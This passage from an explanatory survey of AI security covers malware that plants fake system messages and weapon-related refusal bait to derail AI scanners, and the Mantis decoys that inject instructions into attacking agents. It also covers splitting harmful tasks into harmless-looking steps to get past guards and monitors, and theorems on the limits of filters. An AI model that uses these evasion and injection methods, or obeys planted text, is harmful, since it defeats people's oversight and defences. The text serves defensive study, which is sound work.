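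In December 2025 Koi Security reported a similar message in a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and stole passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. It also contained an unused line describing the code as legitimate and already tested. The Hacker News (2025) counted 18,988 downloads, but the line may not have contributed to them. Another scanner had flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but npm had never removed the package, and the vulnerability databases had not extended the warning to later versions. Koi's scanner looks for text of this kind, which helped the company find the package, but Koi doesn't know whether the line fooled any tool.

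In several cases from 2026, attackers tried to stop the analysis altogether. Schneier, in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a description of malware called Hades. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* places Hades in a longer campaign against public code registries. Its main file opens with a comment containing fake system instructions and text about biological and nuclear weapons. If the model refuses to continue, it never reaches the malicious code. According to SC Media, researchers at the security company Socket said this was "not a magical bypass", because conventional scans still work, but could defeat naive systems that use a language model first. There is one informal report of success. In *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, Tom's Hardware says a user gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and the chat paused,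 but calls the test unscientific.

*macOS.Gaslight* (SentinelLABS, 2026) describes a program that steals data from Macs. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about a full disk or an expired session for example, formatted like an analysis tool's own messages. An AI agent that treated them as real might stop its analysis, but SentinelLABS reports no case of this happening.

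The security company ESET found a similar trick in an attack on a target in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), published on ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity, reports that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment in one of its scripts. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but this does not show that the trick worked. The article also mentions an npm package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious script, apparently to exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Attackers could put any of these texts in a phishing email to target a model that sorts suspicious messages.

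None of these reports shows that planted text got a malicious file past a company's defences. But researchers mostly learn about files that somebody caught, so any successes would probably go unreported.

A refusal helps the attacker if the system then lets the file through. If the system sends the file to a person instead, the comment draws attention to the malware, since few legitimate programs contain a request about nuclear weapons. ESET's Juraj Janosik argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails* (2026) that AI analysis needs other layers behind it, some of them cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells such layers, but his argument is sound, because a comment doesn't change what a program does when it runs. Running a suspicious file in isolation can also fail, though, as Hades reportedly wipes itself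 when it detects such a test environment.

### Mantis

An intruder's agent chooses its next step by reading the replies of the system it is attacking. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a two-part open-source defence that exploits this reliance on replies.

The first part is a set of decoys, fake services that run beside the real ones and seem easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins or a login page with an obvious database flaw. The second part, the injection manager, waits until a visitor exploits a decoy and then adds text to the decoy's reply. Terminal formatting codes or page comments hide this text from people, but a model that processes the raw reply still reads it. The injection manager waits because Pasquini and colleagues take the exploit as evidence that the visitor is hostile, and because they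 found that an agent is easier to steer once it has made some progress.

The defender chooses one of two aims. In a tarpit, the text sends the agent into a fake file system that keeps creating new folders as the agent explores, so the search never ends. The search also becomes expensive, because each folder can list thousands of others and model providers charge by the amount of text processed. In a counterstrike, the text gets the agent to run a program that gives the defender control of the intruder's machine.

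The researchers tested Mantis against three open-source attack agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The targets were practice machines with very simple flaws, which made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could break in before it tried a decoy. Each agent had up to 30 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination ten times. A run counted as a success for Mantis if the agent fell for the trap and failed to break into the real target. They report a success rate of about 95%. The table totals the runs in their main experiment.

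| Decoy and aim | Runs | Mantis won | Agent broke into the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 150 | not applicable | 89% |
| File server, counterstrike | 150 | 99% | 0% |
| Login page, counterstrike | 150 | about 90% | 4% |
| File server, tarpit | 150 | 95% | 3% |

The login page did worse mainly because some agents made mistakes in the break-in and moved on before they received the planted text. On two harder machines, Mantis misdirected the agent every time, but the agent had also failed there without Mantis, so those runs don't show that Mantis protected anything.

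Like many tests of injection detectors, these did not include adaptive attacks. Pasquini and colleagues accept that intruders could tell their agents to avoid known decoys or filter out known phrases. They argue that this would often require a person to supervise the agent, which would make attacks slower and more expensive. But an intruder only has to write a filter once, and can practise against Mantis in private because its code is public.

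All the models tested date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test of Mantis on current agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) still describes disrupting attack agents through their surroundings as a new research direction.

### Decoy pages for crawlers

Website owners have a milder version of the same problem with crawlers, programs that collect web pages, often to train AI models. An owner can list forbidden pages in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore it. In March 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for their owners, introduced AI Labyrinth. When this tool detects an unwelcome crawler, it offers links to AI-written pages instead of blocking the crawler. Human visitors can't see the links. The pages contain accurate scientific material unrelated to the site, so the crawler wastes time and computing power on them. A visitor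 that follows several of these links in a row is very probably a program, and this behaviour helps Cloudflare recognise it later.

AI Labyrinth gives the crawler no instructions, so it works whether or not a model would follow them. It also doesn't alert the crawler's operator immediately, as a block would. But the operator can easily limit the number of wasted visits by capping how many pages the crawler takes from any one site, for example at 500.

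### Visitors who don't deserve the trap

Most site owners want search engines to visit. Cloudflare marks its decoy pages so that search engines leave them out of their results, and an owner who builds a similar trap can list it in robots.txt to keep out crawlers that obey the file. The system may still mistake a small search engine for an unwelcome crawler and give it decoys instead of the site's real pages. The owner would then lose some visitors.

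Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, may read text that sighted visitors don't see because it is tiny or the same colour as the background. Pasquini and colleagues mention zero-size text as another way to hide their instructions. A blind visitor might then hear a baffling order to run a command. Screen readers skip page comments and properly hidden links, but an AI assistant that describes the page to the visitor might process even the comments, and could act on them.

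A security researcher's agent is the hardest case, because it may behave exactly like an intruder's. Pasquini and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that anyone who exploits a decoy is malicious, but a tester hired to attack the company's systems would exploit it too. The company can exempt that tester, but not an independent researcher it has never heard of. The file server was the most effective decoy in the tests, but it provides the weakest evidence of bad intent. Anonymous login is a standard way to download public files from such servers, so a visitor could set off Mantis without breaking into anything.

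### Delaying, misinforming and striking back

How much these mistakes matter depends on what the trap does. Delaying a visitor is the easiest to justify, because owners can generally choose what their own servers send, and an honest visitor loses only time and perhaps a little money. A trap designed to run up a large bill is harder to justify, because the intruder may be using a stolen account and someone else will have to pay.

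Companies have long misled intruders by putting false passwords and documents on decoy machines, and they raise an alarm when someone uses this false material. Honest visitors rarely have a reason to look on these machines, but false statements on public web pages can mislead readers or end up in a model's training data. Cloudflare said it used accurate material to avoid spreading misinformation.

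Supporters of striking back argue that the police rarely act in time and that a victim who controls the intruder's machine can stop the attack and find out who is behind it. They can add that Mantis only puts text on the defender's own server and that the intruder's agent chooses to run the command.

The law in many countries is against defenders who use planted text to attack an intruder's computer. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims who break into an attacker's computer. It also covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting a command, so defenders may be liable even if the intruder's agent ran the command itself. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have given victims a limited legal defence, but neither became law.

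Striking back also raises a strong ethical objection. Intruders often work through computers they have already taken over, so a counterstrike may damage a hospital's machine or interfere with a police investigation. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge the legal and ethical problems, and ran their experiments only on isolated machines. They also point out that a skilled intruder can run the agent in a sealed environment, where a counterstrike achieves little. The people most exposed to a counterstrike are therefore careless intruders, the owners of hijacked computers and researchers caught by mistake. A tarpit works even against a sealed agent and does much less harm to the wrong visitor, so a company has little reason to choose the counterstrike.

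### If models learn to ignore planted text

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text protects an intruder's agent as well as a company's email assistant. GPT-6 Astra, which never followed the planted posts in OpenAI's message-board test, would probably be harder for Mantis to steer than the models of 2024. But other recent models are still vulnerable. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you* describes a 2026 demonstration by the AI Now Institute. Text planted in a software library got coding agents to run a malicious program while reviewing the library's security. The same text worked on four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though the article gives no success rate.

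Intruders can also add defences of their own. *PromptArmor* (2025) presents one that uses a separate model to find and remove planted text before the agent reads it, and claims that this withstands adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that claim, because its attacking program adapted over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on a model to protect itself. The only defence that held used ordinary code to check the model's output, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

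That study was about models leaking secrets, and a company rarely gets hundreds of rounds with one intruder. Still, intruders can also use ordinary code to limit their own agent. A short program can stop the agent after 50 folders, or prevent it from running anything it has downloaded, even if planted text has steered the model.

Some planted text works even on a model that ignores instructions in its input. A false password can fool such a model, just as it can fool a person. Text about nuclear weapons can make the model refuse to continue, or cause a separate guard to stop it. SentinelLABS advises builders of analysis tools to be ready to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. Malware analysts can do this because they have other ways to examine a file, but an intruder's agent has to keep reading replies from the system it is attacking.

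## Harm assembled from steps that each pass inspection

Most of the attacks described so far succeed because a component makes a mistake or follows hostile text. But a composed system can also do harm when every component is safe and its guards correctly judge each request harmless on its own, because some harm arises only when components or requests are combined.

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees runs an anonymous survey, and one response criticises a director. The response records only the writer's office, job grade and year of joining. A manager asks an AI assistant with access to the staff database for three lists: the 40 people in that office, the 100 in that grade and the 100 who joined in that year. Managers may request any of these lists, and each has ordinary uses, such as planning a fire drill or a pay review. If the three traits are unrelated, the chance that any colleague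 shares all of them with the writer is about 10% (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1). The manager can therefore probably identify the critic by finding the one person on all three lists.

A guard that scores each query separately would allow all three. A stricter rule, such as refusing any list of fewer than 30 names, would make no difference. The harm also depends on the survey's promise of anonymity, which none of the queries mentions.

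### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem in general form, treating a forbidden text as a set of parts plus a structure that joins them. If each part is permitted, a user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations and put them together. One example is ransomware, whose individual functions can all be harmless. A filter can apply its rule perfectly to every answer and still not prevent the user from assembling the forbidden program.

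In the extreme case, a filter permits only two answers. A user could let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. This works only if the model follows the user's encoding instructions and no input guard blocks them.

The argument is limited because the attacker must know how the parts fit together. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a model that supplies the letters doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know their order. A permitted part is useful only if it contains something the attacker lacks and the attacker can do the rest. Glukhov and colleagues show that filtering individual answers can't guarantee safety, but how much an attacker gains in practice varies by case.

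*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up by Glukhov's group, concludes that developers should consider what an answer helps someone infer, as well as whether the answer itself is dangerous. It adds that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to honest users.

### One model that refuses and one that doesn't

The parts can also come from different models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied. In one test, they tried to produce 300 programs, each with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, because it refused, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2% of the time, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time.

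When Llama did every part of the task itself, it succeeded only 3% of the time, so dividing the task was not enough. The gain came from Claude's help with the difficult but harmless part, which even a perfect guard around Claude would have had no reason to block.

The gain depended on the weaker model. With Claude's help, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24% to 50%, but Mixtral 8x7B's rose only from 25% to 31%. These figures are approximate, because Claude had written the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results. A test with explicit images is a useful check, because the researchers labelled the images themselves without knowing which system had made them. On three sets of 100 prompts, the combined models succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 12% on any set.

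Splitting a task seems to help an attacker most when the model's own refusals are strong. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested attacks using 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models tend to refuse. On GPT-5, an attacker got 1.3% of the answers right by asking directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreak methods, and 50.6% by splitting the questions into harmless-looking ones. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

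Current agents show the same weakness. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven models on 253 harmful office tasks, such as stealing data or tampering with invoices. Six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given each as a single request. When the researchers sent the steps of a task in separate conversations, these six models refused at least one step in 6% to 17% of tasks. The share of tasks they completed in full rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%.

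Three guard models judged about 97% of the separate steps harmless. But splitting the tasks also left revealing details out of individual requests, so part of the effect comes from disguise rather than from harm that exists only when the steps are combined. Most failures on the split tasks came from the agent's mistakes rather than refusals.

### A planning model that splits the task itself

In those experiments, an attacker divided the work. In many composed systems, the planning model normally does this, and guards then check its steps. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single ordinary-sounding request from an employee could lead to a plan that breaks company policy.

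In one scenario, an employee asks for live customer account data to be made available on board members' personal devices before a meeting. The planning model proposes to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they send customers' personal data outside the company without the required approval. An honest employee could easily make the same request.

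The researchers ran 14 scenarios in finance, computer security and human resources, and counted ten (71%) as confirmed violations. With a smaller planning model, the figure was 36%, partly because that model failed to produce a plan in five scenarios.

They report that every step passed six families of classifier, but only two of the six counted towards that result. A third family flagged 16 of the 42 steps, and a fourth, run on whole plans, flagged 11 of 14. Neither would have been much use, because the third also flagged 7 of 24 harmless steps and the fourth flagged all 8 harmless plans.

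The researchers' defence combined a judge model, which reads the whole plan and must cite the policy clause the plan breaks, with fixed rules that track where data goes. It caught all ten confirmed cases and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. However, a case counted as confirmed only if the judge model had labelled the plan unsafe, so the defence could not have missed one. The data rules provide better evidence because they weren't used to confirm cases and still flagged nine of the ten, but the same researchers had written them with these kinds of violation in mind. With only eight harmless plans, the result is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 31%.

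When another language model examined the steps one at a time, it found a violation in a single step in all 14 scenarios. The cases are therefore not clean examples of harm that exists only in combination, and a better step-by-step check might have caught them. Ahad and colleagues' first two theorems do not prove their claim that no such improvement can solve the problem. The first states only that a plan passes if no step reaches a classifier's threshold, which is true by definition. The second relies on the existing classifiers' verdicts, so it doesn't show what a better classifier would do.

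### Can a better step-by-step check close the gap?

There is a stronger argument for the same conclusion, and it doesn't depend on those 14 cases. It has four premises:

1. The check receives one step at a time and has no information about the others.
2. Some harmful combinations consist entirely of steps that also occur, in the same words, in harmless work.
3. The check allows those steps when they are part of harmless work.
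4. No other defence stands between the steps and the harm.

If all four hold, the check allows every step of such a combination, and the harm occurs. A more accurate classifier doesn't help, because the inputs it would need to separate are identical.

The reasoning is valid, but its premises can be disputed. In practice, the steps of a harmful task often differ from those of harmless work. Brown and colleagues trained a guard on examples of the attack it would face, then gave it single pieces of forbidden and permitted tasks. The guard scored the forbidden piece higher 76% of the time, compared with 60% for an untrained guard and 50% for guessing. Single steps carry some evidence of harm, but often too little to justify blocking them.

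Designers could also block the ambiguous steps. In the survey example, the company could forbid all lists by job grade, but then nobody could use one to plan a pay review. If a step has a thousand harmless uses for every harmful one, blocking it stops a thousand legitimate tasks for each harmful task it prevents.

Giving the check more information is usually more practical. A guard that receives all three queries from the survey example can work out that the lists overlap in one name and refuse before the assistant runs any of them. It only has to remember the plan. But the manager could ask for each list on a different day, so that no plan contains more than one query.

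### Monitors that read the whole conversation

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation as it grows, so it can connect steps that the user requests at different times. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and agents. Some conversations contained harmful tasks split into steps, and others prompt injections.

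They measured whether and when a monitor flagged a harmful conversation. A flag counted as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than when the agent carried out the overall goal. The table gives results for four monitors built on Gemma 4, an open model. The ranking columns show how often a monitor scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. In the two middle columns, monitors could raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

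| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks: correct ranking | Split tasks: flagged at any point | Split tasks: well-timed first flag | Injections: correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only; the agent's action | 90.4% | 78.4% | 33.4% | 92.1% |
| Whole conversation; what the tasks add up to | 96.0% | 95.6% | 16.6% | 52.1% |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 95.2% | 94.3% | 43.3% | 98.5% |
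| Suspicious passages picked from the conversation | 95.3% | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.0% |

Reading the whole conversation helped, but the monitor that read one message at a time already ranked conversations well. Many of these split tasks must have contained a step that looked suspicious by itself. The monitor that assessed the tasks' combined effect detected prompt injections little better than chance, so a company that adopts a monitor for one threat may get almost no protection against another.

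Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag still prevents the harm, and of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, only one came before the conversation contained anything harmful. The low timing figures therefore partly reflect strict scoring. But early flags can interrupt people whose request the agent would have refused anyway. When the agent refused as soon as a request became harmful, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models.

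A 10% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for a large service. Gemma 4 wrote all the simulated conversations, so real misuse may look different.

### Memory that covers an account

A user can evade a monitor that checks each conversation separately by starting a new conversation for each step. *Magnet* (2026) argues that the lack of memory between sessions is the main reason current systems fail to detect such misuse. A monitor that covers a whole account has to recognise the user each time and select what to store. It can't test every combination of queries, because even 400 queries form more than ten million groups of three.

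The simplest method keeps only the most recent queries, but a user can push the harmful ones out with harmless filler. If one query in 50 belongs to the harmful task, the latest 100 contain only about two of its steps. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 queries that a guard had scored as most harmful, however old they were, and a language model judged these together with each new query. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the rate of correct ranking rose from 71% to 86%, but with a smaller trained guard it rose only from 76% to 79%. Filler could still cause many more false alarms.

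This method also works only if the steps of a harmful task score higher than ordinary queries. If they look like everyday work, as the three staff lists do, they may not score high enough for the monitor to keep them. *Magnet* proposes recording what a user has got the system to produce over time instead of trying to infer intent, but someone still has to decide which outputs are dangerous together.

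### Steps on several companies' systems, and the cost in privacy

One company's records don't show what an attacker does with other companies' models. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that attackers might use different models for different steps. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, even if Claude's developer had kept every request, its records would have covered only the harmless half of the attack.

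Companies could exchange records to detect these attacks, but they would have to include the records of ordinary customers, because the separate steps may raise no suspicion. Even then, the records would not cover an open model such as Llama 2, which an attacker can run on a private computer without sending records to anyone.

A company can more easily stop harm that has to pass through its own systems. In the scenario with the board's devices, the customer data leaves in one final step, where the company can use information-flow control (explained in a later section) to check where the data came from. This doesn't help against someone who assembles a harmful program outside those systems from harmless answers.

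Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a mechanism for surveillance of users' interactions, and giving the monitor a longer memory makes that surveillance more intrusive. A store of each customer's 30 most alarming queries would be especially sensitive, because it might include a patient's questions about an overdose or a novelist's questions about a murder. Anyone who stole it could also combine harmless-looking entries to identify a customer, just as the manager identified the critic.

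Deleting records sooner reduces this risk but limits how far back the monitor can check. If a company keeps them for 30 days, as Anthropic began to do around the release of Claude Fable 5, it can't connect two steps taken two months apart. Keeping them for a year would force the attacker to wait longer between steps, but would expose a year of every honest customer's conversations to theft or misuse.

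## Proofs about what filters cannot do

Glukhov and colleagues' argument against filters relies on a user splitting a forbidden request into permitted parts, but other researchers have tried to prove limits that apply even when the request is sent whole. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems about what AI cannot do and found that some do not apply widely because they are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions.

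One way to find an assumption that a theorem depends on is to test the theorem on a filter that blocks everything. This filter is useless, but no harmful input gets past it, so a proof that every filter fails must assume that the filter lets harmless inputs through. It also helps to test the theorem on an assistant that accepts only a menu of twenty requests, all checked by its designers, and on a filter with as much computing power as the model it guards.

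### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them. Designers often add a detector to an image classifier because detection seems easier.

In this theorem, a detector either names an image's class or rejects the image. It is robust for an image at distance d if it names the unaltered image correctly and either correctly names or rejects every altered version within d. A classifier can't reject, so a robust one must correctly name every altered version within d. Given a detector that is robust at distance d, Tramèr builds a classifier that is robust at distance d/2 for at least as large a share of images. The theorem holds for any distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

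Suppose the images show handwritten 3s and 7s, and a detector is robust at distance 4 for a particular 3. An attacker alters this image by a distance of 2. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the altered image. The detector can't answer "7", because the alteration is smaller than 4. If it answers "3", the classifier gives the same answer.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 2 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is exactly 2 away and the detector names it correctly.
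3. The search may find a different accepted image first. That image is within 2 of the altered one, which is 2 from the original, so it is at most 4 from the original. The detector can't call it a 7 either, and the classifier correctly answers "3".

If the attacker had altered the image by 3, the search might have missed the original and found an image 5 away from it, which the detector could classify as a 7.

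Engineers use the same principle to correct errors in messages. If the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111, a receiver can detect up to four wrong digits, because it takes five to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct up to two by choosing the nearer valid message.

The new classifier is far too slow to use. Even if the search only leaves each pixel of a 784-pixel digit image unchanged or makes it one step lighter or darker, there are about 10³⁷⁴ images to try. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that progress on robust classifiers is limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. Anyone who claims to have an extraordinarily robust detector is therefore also implying that a classifier almost as extraordinary is possible.

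Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. Most papers gave separate error rates, which he combined into a lower limit on accuracy under attack:

accuracy under attack ≥ 1 − (ordinary errors + false alarms + misses)

One detector for small colour photographs had 5% ordinary errors, 20% false alarms and 19% misses against attacks at distance 4, which gives an accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a slow classifier could then reach 56% at distance 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The paper that proposed the detector also claimed robustness for handwritten digits at a distance larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different one, which is enough for an attacker to turn one digit into another.

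For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier beat the best known one. Tramèr describes the margin as large, but for one detector it was only 7% against 5%. None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most of them tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance d/2 yields a slow detector robust at distance d. Letting a system reject inputs can therefore double the distance at which it is robust, but going further would take a better classifier. Systems with proven robustness fit this pattern. One classifier was provably right on 39% of photographs when each pixel could change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, and one detector achieved 37% at 8/255.

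A detector that rejects everything doesn't contradict the theorem. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, so this detector's error rate is 100%, and the theorem guarantees only a classifier that does no worse. A detector that accepts only twenty stored images can be robust if images of different classes are far enough apart, but it rejects every new photograph. The theorem assumes nothing about computing power, so it applies even to a detector as powerful as the model.

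The result is harder to apply to language. The theorem holds if the distance between two texts is the number of changed words, but a jailbreak writer can change every word. Tramèr notes that the theorem also doesn't cover printed patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route.

### A filter with less time than the model

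Guards are usually smaller and faster than the models they protect, because a guard as large as the model would roughly double the cost of each answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference.

Their main theorem applies to any source of varied, harmless prompts. For each such source, there is a language model and a way of writing adversarial prompts that make it produce harmful answers. No filter much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones, and they take about as long to write.

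The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message in a way that takes little time to set up but a set amount of computation to undo. Extra processors don't speed up the recovery, because each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have several candidates, whose security rests on unproven but widely studied assumptions.

Suppose a filter can spend one second on a prompt and the model can spend 30. A request hidden in a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve passes the filter, which runs out of time while the prompt still looks harmless. The model solves the puzzle and follows the request. If the designers give the filter 15 seconds, it can solve that puzzle too, but the attacker can switch to one that takes 25. The attacker runs out of usable puzzles only when the filter has about as much time as the model.

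The theorem does not apply to a filter that blocks everything, because it covers only filters that accept harmless prompts with high probability. It also does not apply to the menu of twenty requests, because it assumes there are a great many harmless prompts for a hostile one to resemble. A choice among twenty requests carries little more than four bits of information, which is too little to hide a message in.

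The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would make little sense, since a company could use it in place of the model, and would otherwise have to make sure the filter itself was safe. A company might still pay for one to check its riskiest requests, but it would need a less powerful filter to pick those out, and the theorem applies to that filter.

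Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes nearly all practical computation. In both, the model helps the attacker. Either the two share a secret key, or the model holds the private half of a key pair and the attacker has the public half. Even a powerful filter fails because it lacks the secret. These results matter to a company that doesn't trust the supplier of its model, but an outsider attacking an honestly built model has no such help.

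The main theorem shows that no fast filter works for every possible model, not that every model has prompts a fast filter must miss. The model in the proof solves puzzles hidden in its prompts and obeys what it finds, which Ball and colleagues accept is contrived. They still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is broader than what they prove. In defence of contrived examples, they point to a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network that seemed artificial until someone used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason to take odd weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't show whether ordinary language models have this one.

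The theorem also doesn't rule out two kinds of guard described earlier. It covers only filters without access to the guarded model's internal values. Anthropic's probe uses those values, which may reflect a hidden request if the model has worked it out. The second kind is an output guard, which could stop the answer if the harm is plain from the text.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for output guards. For every model, there is a second model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem concerns harm that neither the model nor the filter can assess directly. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The theorem is much more relevant to advice whose consequences nobody can easily foresee than to instructions for a weapon, which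 an expert can recognise.

Some filters reword a prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail if the hidden part of the prompt survives the kinds of edit the filter makes. Their proof uses watermarks, which are statistical marks in a text that are designed to survive editing, so it gives no reason to expect a filter to fail if its edits would destroy such marks.

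### Gödel's theorem and finite sets of guardrails

The broadest claim is that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. In June 2026, NIST announced *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, as a proof of this claim. Vassilev is a senior scientist at NIST. Help Net Security reported that there is always a prompt that makes an AI system ignore its rules.

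The argument draws on Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev's preprint adapts a version from 1974 by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. In outline, the proof runs:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
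2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
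4. The search program is short. If n is a million, writing n down takes only 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. A program of 10,020 bits would then print a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement.

This proves that no checker can establish certain truths about blocked prompts, but those truths concern the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guard can block a prompt without finding the shortest program that prints it, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the preprint gives no argument for that step.

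The theorem can't by itself show that a bypass exists, because it doesn't assume that the system is useful or that it accepts open-ended input. It holds even for the filter that blocks everything, since that filter blocks infinitely many prompts and no checker can verify all the facts about their program lengths. Yet nothing gets past that filter. The theorem also holds for the assistant with a menu, which blocks everything except twenty safe requests and so has no bypass either. Since the theorem covers every checker that is a computer program, it still applies when the filter is as powerful as the model.

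Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as satisfying the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker should fail to verify a false one.

If the number of possible prompts is finite and each has a correct verdict, a perfect filter is logically possible, because a table could list every prompt with its verdict. But the table would be too large to build. Just 26 letters and a space allow about 10¹⁴³ texts of 100 characters, and Vassilev rightly says that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model.

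*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails that covers usefulness as well as safety. It considers a guardrail that sits between an agent and a computer and decides whether each program may run. The guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both for any non-trivial kind of danger that depends on what programs do, because such a guardrail could be used to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. The theorem allows a guardrail that blocks everything, since it is sound but not complete. Designers can still have a sound guardrail if they accept false alarms, but the theorem doesn't quantify how many.

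The paper also proves that a finite list of banned programs always misses some dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. A finite list of permitted programs can keep them all out if the designers can establish that each program on the list is safe, but it also blocks many useful programs.

None of this makes Vassilev's practical warning wrong. Researchers have broken most of the guards they have studied closely, and a company would be unwise to assume its own guard is an exception. But the evidence for the warning comes from attacks on real systems, and the proof in the preprint adds little to it.

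### What it costs to find a bypass

A bypass can exist but be useless to an attacker who has no practical way to find it. Encryption with a 128-bit key has a bypass, which is to guess the key. Banks still rely on it, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses a second would take around ten trillion years.

The theorems differ in how much they imply about the difficulty of finding an attack. Tramèr's gives reason to distrust a claim of strong detection, but doesn't estimate how much effort an attack would take. In the theorem by Ball and colleagues, adversarial prompts are easy to write, but only for a model that behaves as the proof requires. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show how to find adversarial prompts, which he sees as an opportunity for defenders.

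He told NIST that his goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that companies employ people to try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, update the guardrails against each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He accepts that this is expensive and gives only partial security.

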